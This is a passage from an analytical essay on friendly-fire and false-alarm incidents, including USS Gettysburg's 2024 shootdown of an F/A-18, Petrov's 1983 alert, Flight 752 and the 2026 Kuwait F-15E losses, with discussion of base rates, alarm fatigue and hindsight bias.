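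The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. Journalists who read it describe a crew poorly prepared to identify friendly aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the finding that the cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A ten-day exercise planned before the deployment had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

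The cruiser *Gettysburg* took no part in planning the strike, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. During the night, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on *Gettysburg* later believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

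Two systems should have corrected them. One was IFF, which now includes an encrypted Mode 5. The other was Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions and identities. Both had been failing on and off for weeks. The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies or no Mode 5 replies, and Link 16 went down that evening from about six until just after nine.

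The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The returning F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", and the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

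At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* fired at a jet that had been refueling other aircraft and was approaching the carrier. The jet's two crew members thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. The pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

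By then people elsewhere in the strike group knew something was wrong. The group's lawyer had seen friendly symbols on what others had called a missile. Somebody said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles within about the first minute of that delay, so only a very quick order could have protected the second jet. For the rest of the delay, *Gettysburg* had no formal order not to fire on the third jet.

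### What silence was worth

Once the watch believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, it was reasonable to treat an unknown contact near the carrier as hostile. The mistake was in the count of landed aircraft, much as the airline schedule had misled the identification supervisor on *Vincennes*. Investigators also blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The operators relied on the two systems to mark friendly aircraft, and took the lack of a mark as evidence that a contact was not friendly.

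Two missing marks are separate pieces of evidence only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose the watch thought each system missed one friendly jet in 20. If the failures were independent, both systems would miss a given friendly jet only once in 400 times, so the two missing marks would multiply the odds of a missile by 400. If a single fault was blocking both systems, and one friendly jet in five was getting no mark from either, the missing marks would multiply the odds by only five.

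The IFF and Link 16 problems may have had the same cause. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one part of the ship's software was delaying both IFF and Link 16 messages, and that nobody had warned the crew. He relied on unnamed sources and published in early 2025, before the investigation was released. Navy officials have since told reporters that a software problem affected IFF on ships across the fleet, which supports part of his account.

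Eyer's sources also said that several people had evidence that the jet was friendly. One operator on *Gettysburg* had received a good Mode 5 reply before the radar coverage shrank. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly but did not persist. If this is right, the captain lacked three largely separate observations, any of which should have counted for more than the shared belief that everyone was already back.

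### "Lack of forceful backup"

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists three causes: too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group and "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake, whatever the colleague's rank, and persisting until someone responds. It resembles what the TADMUS observers scored as supporting behavior in the 1990s.

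The full report also criticizes people outside the ship. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the report's finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

That finding is probably correct for the group as a whole, but it is easier to reach afterwards, when investigators can compare everyone's information. An operator who knows that a jet is friendly may not know that the captain thinks otherwise. The phrase "lack of forceful backup" also doesn't explain why people stayed quiet, and it applies to nearly every accident in which somebody knew better.

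The chain of command may be part of the explanation. The cruiser ran the air battle, and the admiral's staff could overrule it. Eyer calls this "command by negation", which is management by exception applied to people. Officers on the cruiser could take the staff's silence as agreement, while the staff could assume that the crew in charge of air defense knew what they were shooting at. Each group might then have believed that someone was checking the decision, when neither was checking the other.

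Backup from the team also helps only if the captain listens. On *Vincennes*, an officer spoke up, but Rogers acknowledged him and carried on. The *Gettysburg* investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, but they still judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". He left the ship in January 2025, after what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour.

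Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed off on the investigation. Marine Corps Times reports that he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and its proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better backup.

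## Testimony and statistics: the 1983 Soviet missile alert and the cost of false alarms

The crew of *Gettysburg* fired because too few people challenged a false air picture. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, is famous for telling his superiors, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, that a computer's report of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm. He was right. The evidence for his reasoning is mostly his own testimony, which is hard to check. It is easier to settle whether his doubt was reasonable, because the same arithmetic applies to any alarm for a rare event.

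### The night of 26 September

Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a group of satellites watching for the glow of American missiles taking off. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger*, his center had to validate any satellite warning before forwarding it to the main early-warning command center. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which might leave the leadership 15 minutes to decide. The satellites could extend that to perhaps 30.

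In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" on it and a reliability rating of "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, and then for three more. The computers changed the wording from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he had been right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

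The likely cause was sunlight. The satellite viewed the missile fields in Montana from almost 32,000 kilometers up, at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That angle normally also kept reflected sunlight faint, because the light passed through a lot of air. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up, and high clouds could then act as mirrors. *False alarm, nuclear danger* presents this explanation as a guess. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, similarly traces the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight.

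If this explanation is right, the computer counted more launches as more clouds caught the light. All five reports came from one satellite looking at one region, so the later ones added very little evidence to the first.

### The reasons Petrov gave

RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, lists the three reasons most accounts give for Petrov's judgment that the alert was false, though they are not equally strong. Five missiles seemed too few for an American attack, Petrov did not entirely trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

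The number of missiles was the best reason to doubt the alert. Petrov understood that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, since a handful of missiles would leave most Soviet weapons intact to retaliate. The argument isn't conclusive, because an attack on the leadership alone might begin with only a few missiles. But a small attack was much less likely than a large one, and a fault could easily produce five false launch reports.

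He also had grounds for distrusting the system. Podvig reports that it went on combat duty in 1982 and that spacecraft malfunctions and software problems plagued the program. Of the first 13 satellites, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. This record justifies a general distrust, but dead satellites don't send alerts, so it is much weaker evidence of how often a working satellite would report missiles that weren't there.

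The lack of radar confirmation is the weakest reason, at least when Petrov made his decision. A note added to a magazine reprint, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), puts his judgment less than five minutes after the alert began. If the radars could give only about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that take 30 to arrive, they would have detected nothing by then even in a real attack. The Soviet Union had also built radars to detect launches beyond the horizon, but they never worked well enough to matter. The lack of radar detections could have reassured him a quarter of an hour later, as it did American officers when they checked other sensors during false alerts in 1979 and 1980.

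Petrov may have had a better check closer to hand. He told the BBC that a group of "satellite radar operators" had registered no missiles, but that the rules required him to go by the computer. They may have been watching images from the satellites' smaller telescopes, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel. Those images came from the same satellite but did not pass through the same detection software, so they could have exposed a software error at once.

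### How far to trust the account

Petrov's story became public after Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet general, disclosed the incident in a 1993 interview. The false alarm is well supported, but Petrov's reasoning is not, because no published recording or log shows what he thought before he knew the outcome, and his explanations varied. He sometimes spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut", but he told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously strong, since it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

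The Russian research group PIR Center published *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical article by a graduate of its internship program. The article lists other inconsistencies in Petrov's interviews. In some, he said he was forbidden to use what the monitor operators told him, and in others he said their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. The article treats this as embellishment, but forgetting over decades could produce similar inconsistencies, and both statements could be true if he broke the rule.

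Petrov told the BBC that he had never been sure the alert was false and thought the odds were 50-50. This counts in favor of his account, because a man inventing a heroic story would more likely have claimed certainty.

The popular version is also slightly wrong about what he did. The BBC wrote that he decided not to report the launches, but he telephoned headquarters and told his superiors not to believe the warning. According to the note in the reprint, an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff.

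### How close the alert came to a launch order

The BBC described retaliation as Soviet protocol and "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983. Specialists on Soviet forces disagree. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) argues that the Soviet Union never made launch on warning, meaning firing before enemy missiles land, its primary option. Its satellites covered launches from American territory but not from submarines, and its radar network had gaps. The military wanted the system to detect a massive attack, because it expected enough weapons to survive a small one. It also expected hours or days of tension before any nuclear war.

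On this view, several command centers above Petrov's would have examined the alarm. Even if all of them had believed it, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate, and the Soviets would not have launched any missiles until warheads exploded on Soviet soil.

PIR Center's article goes further, quoting Vasily Lata, a retired Russian lieutenant general, who wrote in 2020 that the satellites were still in pilot operation at the time and played no part in the control of nuclear forces. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's statement that they began combat duty in 1982, or with the automatic alert to the General Staff. The article calls the night "an ordinary routine moment", which seems as exaggerated as the claim that Petrov saved the world.

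Podvig's account of Soviet doctrine is more persuasive than the BBC's single sentence, but frightened leaders might not have followed doctrine. Weeks before the alert, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion. Even if Petrov had confirmed the alert, several other obstacles to a disaster would have remained.

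### Hits, misses and thresholds

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, describes the ways an alarm system can be right or wrong. A detector measures something, such as the brightness of an infrared spot, and sounds an alarm when the measurement passes a threshold. If there is a threat, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no threat, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

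Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose brightness readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 when there is no missile and on 3 when there is one:

| Threshold | Missiles detected | False alarms when there is no missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.1% |

Only a better sensor, which moves the two curves further apart, improves both columns.

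The best threshold depends on how common threats are and what each error costs. An alarm is worth sounding when the reading is more likely under a threat than under no threat by a factor of at least

(odds against a threat) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If the odds against a threat are a million to one and a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, an alarm is justified only when the evidence is at least 100 times as likely with a real threat as without one. Designers of safety systems usually regard a miss as far worse than a false alarm, so they set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. This makes sense for a smoke detector but much less for a warning that could start a nuclear war, because acting on a false alarm might do as much harm as missing a real attack.

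### A detector that is 99% accurate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system sounds on 99% of nights when there is an attack and stays silent on 99% of nights when there is none. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. In 10 million such nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also sound on 1% of the other 9,999,900 nights, which makes 99,999 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is

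99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%.

A detector that is 99% accurate is therefore wrong about 999 times out of 1,000 when it sounds an alarm. The 99% measures how often it is right when it is already known whether there is an attack. An officer who hears the siren knows only that it sounded, and has to work out whether an attack is under way. Even if the detector gave a false alarm only once in 10,000 quiet nights, or about once in 27 years, an alarm on an ordinary night would be real only 9% of the time.

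An attack is more likely during a crisis, so an alarm from the same detector is more likely to be real. An alarm from the original detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 99% ÷ 1%, or 99. If the chance of an attack was already 1 in 10, the alarm raises the odds from 1:9 to 11:1.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles can enter the same calculation. Suppose 2% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five then divides the odds by 25:

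| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After allowing for only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (ordinary night) | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 (acute crisis) | 92% | 31% |

These inputs are all invented, and nobody knows the right ones for 1983. The table still shows that Petrov could have been reasonable to doubt a warning that his computer rated as highly reliable, and that the small number of missiles mattered most in a crisis. But if the chance of an attack is 31%, an officer should report the alarm with his reasons for doubting it, rather than tell headquarters with confidence that it is false.

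The case has recently become part of the debate about AI. RIA Novosti's *Путин напомнил о подвиге ракетчика Петрова, спасшего мир от ядерной войны* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 President Vladimir Putin said any algorithm would have taken the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike. That claim is too broad, because a program can include the base rate and the number of missiles as easily as the table does. The difficulty is choosing the numbers, which a person also has to do, even if only by instinct.

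### What false alarms do to people

If most alarms are false, operators will eventually learn this. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz called the result the "cry wolf" effect in a 1984 book. In his experiments, he warned volunteers of an electric shock, canceled it, and then warned them again. They reacted with less fear to the second warning. However, an operator who feels less fear might still respond to an alarm.

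In 1995, James Bliss and two colleagues measured how often people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. They gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students responded roughly in proportion, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest tended to answer all of them or none.

Responding in proportion looks like calibrated trust, but it is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice

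0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

of the time. Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a miss is much worse than a wasted response, answering every alarm is best even when only a quarter are true. The students' behavior makes more sense as a habit from ordinary life, where people can often tell which alarms deserve attention.

Alarms also affect what people do when no alarm is sounding. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and carrying on as normal while it is silent "reliance." Ideally the two would be separate, with compliance depending on how often alarms are right and reliance on how often silence is right. In the illustration above, an officer should doubt an alarm on an ordinary night, since it is almost always wrong, but should trust the machine's silence, since the chance of a missed attack after a silent night is only about 1 in 10 million.

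False alarms seem to reduce people's trust in a warning system's silence as well as in its alarms, even though the silence may be reliable. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report whose results appeared in a journal in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Students steered a cursor while monitoring a second system with an automated aid. An aid prone to misses reduced only their reliance, meaning their trust in its silence. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both their reliance and their compliance, meaning their readiness to respond to its alarms, and hurt their overall performance more. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance a little, so the difference is one of degree.

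Ignoring alarms can have benefits, though. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task resembling flight control while an alert warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less and did better on the flying task, because they had stopped giving attention to an alert that seldom warranted it. A radar operator with 40 other tracks to watch might be right to do the same.

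### Air traffic controllers

The cry-wolf effect that the laboratory results would predict appeared to be absent in a study of air traffic control, where a computer warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records surrounding 497 of these alerts and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to respond late, or not at all, to true ones, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often.

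The most likely explanation is that controllers were not waiting for the alert, and many had already acted before it sounded. They watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so the alert is a second source of information for them. A student in a laboratory usually has little information besides the alarm, and Petrov, by his own account, had little besides what the computer told him.

However, false alerts were not assigned to facilities at random, so busy facilities might have had both more false alerts and better controllers. Also, about half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than a warning system for rare attacks could achieve.

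Other estimates of false alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. This makes the estimates problematic as evidence here, because the method could count a real alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

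The most extreme false-alarm record comes from the upper airspace of part of West Africa. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, about one a day. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4%) false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right almost every time but would have missed the two real ones.

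### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

The controller's habit is reasonable if "ignoring" alerts means not ordering a sharp turn for each one, but not if it means failing to look at the aircraft. A response is worthwhile when the odds that the alert is real exceed the loss from a needless response divided by the loss that a needed one would prevent. With two real alerts in 315, the odds are about 1 to 157. A glance at the two aircraft takes a few seconds and a collision could kill hundreds of people, so every alert is worth a glance. Ordering a sharp turn each time would be a mistake, because needless turns disrupt other traffic and can create new conflicts.

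It is therefore reasonable for operators to discount an alarm when they know its record, still make the quick check, and have another source of information about what is happening. The controllers whom Wickens and colleagues studied apparently met these conditions. Discounting becomes dangerous when the alarm is the only source, or when conditions have changed since the operators learned how often it was wrong. Operators can learn a good deal about a warning system from thousands of peacetime false alarms, but very little about the chance of an attack on a given night.

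A sailor might learn over a quiet month that a radar warning tone is nearly always set off by a friendly ship's radar. The sailor would be right to discount the tone on most nights, but badly wrong to do so once an armed jet had turned toward the sailor's own ship. An operator who has switched the tone off, as later accounts say someone did on *Stark*, will not hear it when it should be taken seriously.

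## Comparing the cases: machine errors, human errors and hindsight

Most of the cases can be sorted by whether the machine's output was right and whether the crew acted on it. Petrov was right to doubt his computer. Captain Rogers's computer was correct, and he would have done better to believe it.

| | Crew acted on the output | Crew departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles, 2003 | *Vincennes*, 1988 |
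| **Output wrong** | Patriot shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003 | Petrov, 1983; Alpha Battery, 2003 |

Always trusting the machine would probably have saved the 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655, because Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with no military transponder code. But in 2003, Patriot crews acted on their machine's labels and shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. In 1983, the same rule would have meant confirming a false warning of five missiles that was caused by a satellite fault. Always distrusting the machine is no safer, since Patriot crews who did so would have spared both jets but let nine ballistic missiles through.

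*Stark* fits no cell, because its radar showed the Iraqi jet correctly but gave no recommendation that the crew could follow or reject. *Gettysburg* fits two cells, depending on what counts as the output. The radar showed the jet's position correctly, and the watch team mistook the jet for a missile. But if the missing friendly mark counts as an output, the machine was wrong and the team followed it.

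Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, sorts errors by what people do with information. A Type I error is overlooking or misunderstanding available information, and a Type II error is accepting misleading information or reading one's own assumptions into the situation. He classes *Stark* as Type I and suggests that *Vincennes* might be Type II. Type I fits *Stark*, but *Vincennes* arguably fits both types, since its crew overlooked a correct altitude and also assumed the aircraft was an F-14.

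### Flight 752

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops used. Iranian commanders expected a counterattack, put their air defenses on the highest alert and moved missile units to temporary positions around Tehran. A little over four hours later, one of those units fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died.

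Iranian investigators traced the shootdown to a misaligned radar. Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range missile system. A crew must reset the unit's direction reference after moving it, and this crew had not done so correctly. The interim report put the error at 107 degrees and the final report at 105.

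Simple arithmetic shows how badly this would mislead an operator. An aircraft to the southeast has a bearing of 135 degrees, and

135 + 105 = 240,

which lies between southwest and west. An aircraft flying northwest, on a heading of 315 degrees, would seem to be flying at 60 degrees, between northeast and east. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport would therefore look like something arriving from the direction of Iraq.

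According to the interim report, as described in WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020), the operator then notified his command of the object and identified it as a threat. Nobody replied to tell him that it was the flight to Kyiv, which the military had cleared for departure, and he fired without the approval that Iranian procedure required.

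The main outside review is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The Canadian team accepted that the misalignment was likely and had no information contradicting the claim that the operator fired without approval. But it thought this explanation left out most of the causes. Nine other flights had left the airport that day before Flight 752, eight of them after Iran launched its missiles. The misalignment should have distorted their tracks too, giving the operator's superiors several chances to notice it.

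Iran says the unit moved at 4:54 a.m. and stayed on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off at 6:12. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on high alert would have sat idle, and pointed out that four flights departed during that time. But if the unit was on standby, nobody could have used those flights to catch the error. Only Iran has the records that could show whether it was.

Both governments had an interest in their own version of events. Iran's account blamed one junior operator rather than the officials who had kept the airspace open near a missile unit on alert without warning airlines. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, and its team relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The stronger part of Canada's case rests on the public facts that Iran chose to keep the airport open and did not warn airlines.

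In the Flight 752 shootdown, as in the Patriot shootdowns, an operator followed a wrong output, although this output was wrong only because people had set the machine up badly. It is less clear whether the operator showed automation bias. A wrong direction reference would not have changed the aircraft's measured height or speed, so he may have had evidence that it was an airliner, but nobody has published what he looked at. The Canadian review's chapter on *Command and Control Failures* adds that an Iranian coordination center had the civilian flight data, and that Iran has never shown whether anyone passed it to the unit.

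### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

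Most people first suspected a ground battery. The Wall Street Journal then quoted unnamed officials who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles soon after Iranian drones crossed the border, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). That report is compatible with the early official statements, which, as Ryan notes in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air.

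Nine months later, the cause is still not public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses and gives no explanation.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Kuwaiti forces shot down the jets by mistake | Official American statement |
| One Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired all three missiles | Unnamed officials; no public confirmation |
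| The pilot used heat-seeking missiles at close range | Analysts' reading of unauthenticated videos |
| An Iranian air raid caused the confusion | Three masked pilots on Iranian state television |
| IFF failed or had the wrong codes | Speculation |

In June, Binnie (2026) reported the Iranian pilots' story in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* and described the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated.

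If a fighter did fire, a faulty IFF reply alone would not explain it. According to The Aviationist, standard Western procedure calls for a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye when other means fail. The F-15E has no sensor to warn of an approaching heat-seeking missile, which could explain why one of the jets appears to fly straight and level until the explosion.

In TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot speculated that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that "he's seen what he wanted to see". That would be close to scenario fulfillment, but the former pilot called even this explanation "bordering on implausible". He thought one accidental launch was conceivable but ruled out three.

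TWZ also thought it very unlikely that a pilot would misidentify friendly jets three times in a row. But a pilot who mistakes a formation for an Iranian one may fire on every aircraft in it, so the three shots could have come from a single mistake. TWZ's argument is much stronger against accidental launches, which would have to happen separately.

The incident can't go in the table yet. Nobody has published what the fighter's radar and IFF displayed, or what controllers told the pilot.

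### The cases nobody investigates

Errors that someone catches rarely lead to an inquiry, so even a complete table of known incidents would be a poor and possibly very misleading guide to how much crews should trust machines.

Suppose a machine gives crews 10,000 outputs, 9,900 of them right and 100 wrong. Crews act on 99% of the right ones and reject half of the wrong ones. They therefore make 99 mistakes by rejecting right outputs and 50 by acting on wrong ones. Suppose also that every mistake causes a disaster that leads to an inquiry.

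An analyst who saw only the 149 inquiry reports would conclude that always following the machine would prevent 99 disasters and leave 50. But the rule would leave 100, because the 50 wrong outputs that crews had been catching would now cause disasters too. It would therefore prevent only 49, about half as many as the analyst concluded.

Petrov's refusal to believe his alert became public only because a retired general mentioned it ten years later, and Alpha Battery's refusal only because soldiers talked to a journalist. Nobody knows how many similar decisions stayed private. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers know every output the participants saw.

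### Judging a decision by how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He asked them to estimate, from the facts in the account, how likely each of four endings had been. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a chance of about 34% on average. Students told that the British had won put it at about 57%. Those told of a different ending gave a higher estimate for that ending instead.

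Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students considered relevant. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect persisted. An investigator who tries to ignore the outcome may therefore fail. In hindsight, the airliner's altitude looks like the most important reading in the *Vincennes* incident, but for the crew it was one of dozens on several screens.

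Outcome bias is a related error in which people judge a decision by its result, even when they know the risks that the decision-maker faced. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five studies in 1988. They described medical decisions and gambles to students, gave them all the information that the decision-maker had, and varied the outcome. In one case, a surgeon performed a risky heart operation, and the patient either lived or died. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

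Much of the praise for Petrov relies on hindsight. He recalled putting the odds of a real attack at 50-50. At those odds, an officer who reports a malfunction would deprive his leaders of a true warning half the time. If missiles had landed, the same telephone call would count among the worst errors an officer ever made. The best defense of his decision is that he had good reasons for it before anyone knew the outcome, and those reasons suggest that his estimate of the chance of an attack was probably too high.

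Alpha Battery's officers had orders to launch and did not. If the symbol had been a missile, investigators might have treated the officers' careful study of the flight data as a fatal delay. The officers on *Stark* also delayed, and the Navy ended two careers. Their failure to take easy precautions would have been a mistake even if the pilot had turned away, but probably no one would have reprimanded them for it.

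In the *Vincennes* inquiry, by contrast, Rogers's superiors judged his decision reasonable even though it killed 290 people. Perhaps they set the outcome aside, as Baron and Hershey's students could not. They also had reasons to be lenient, since blaming Rogers would have called into question the orders and the warship the Navy had given him. Rochlin notes that Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, with a citation that did not mention the airliner.

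A bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the reviewers know less than the crew did. If a battery's recorders failed, as they reportedly did in the F/A-18 shootdown, the result is one of the few clues to how well the crew was reading its screens. Baron and Hershey's students had the same information as the decision-maker, so they had no such reason to judge the decision by its outcome. A board could check its own judgment for this bias by giving the file, with the outcome removed, to officers who don't know the case, mixed in with files from engagements that ended well.

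### Causes before the crew sat down

Several scholars think the main cause of these errors lies outside the operator's state of mind. Their explanations differ, but all predict that a different crew in the same situation would probably have made the same mistake. The evidence is mixed. Alpha Battery held its fire with the same equipment as the battery that shot down White's jet, but mistaken engagements remained common in the later Patriot test that Hawley cites.

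In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however good their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, so each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow doubted that any organization could give people on the spot the freedom to use their judgment, which complex systems require, while keeping the strict central control that tightly coupled systems require. Extra safety devices may only add more parts that can interact.

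The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. Overlapping radars may have produced a false missile track, a second battery seemed to confirm it, and an order to get ready led to a launch because the system was in automatic mode. The theory would be a better explanation than operator bias if each fault had been harmless by itself, nobody had predicted the combination, and skeptical crews given the same displays still fired. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because the Army's tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

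Rochlin belonged to a group of researchers who drew a more hopeful lesson from American aircraft carriers, where crews run dangerous, complicated operations with few accidents. They credited experienced operators and a habit of learning from failure for this. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects in *Machine Failing* that many of those studies covered operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals.

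In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, even though the pilots had flown past the helicopters to identify them by eye. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer, explained the shootdown as a result of "practical drift", in which each unit slowly departs from the written rules because its own way of working is more convenient. This causes no harm while the units have little to do with one another, but when they have to work together, each assumes that the others are following the rules.

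The rules required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews had long been going in first. They also kept using a transponder code that the fighters were not checking for inside the zone. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft there, and they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Their expectation clearly affected what they saw, but Snook asked why such a reasonable expectation had become false.

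Records from ordinary days would be the best evidence for drift. If most Iranian crews skipped parts of the alignment procedure, or most watches in the Gulf left the close-in gun on standby, then the crew involved in the disaster was behaving normally and its own biases explain little. Investigators rarely collect such records, because their inquiries start from the day of the accident.

By Navy tradition, a captain answers for everything on his ship, so the *Vincennes* board, which reported within about three weeks, focused on whether Rogers was justified in firing, given what he had heard. Rochlin thought it should have focused on why he had heard so much false information. Once the board had found no misconduct and the Navy had decided that Aegis worked, the only explanation left was the misfortunes of war.

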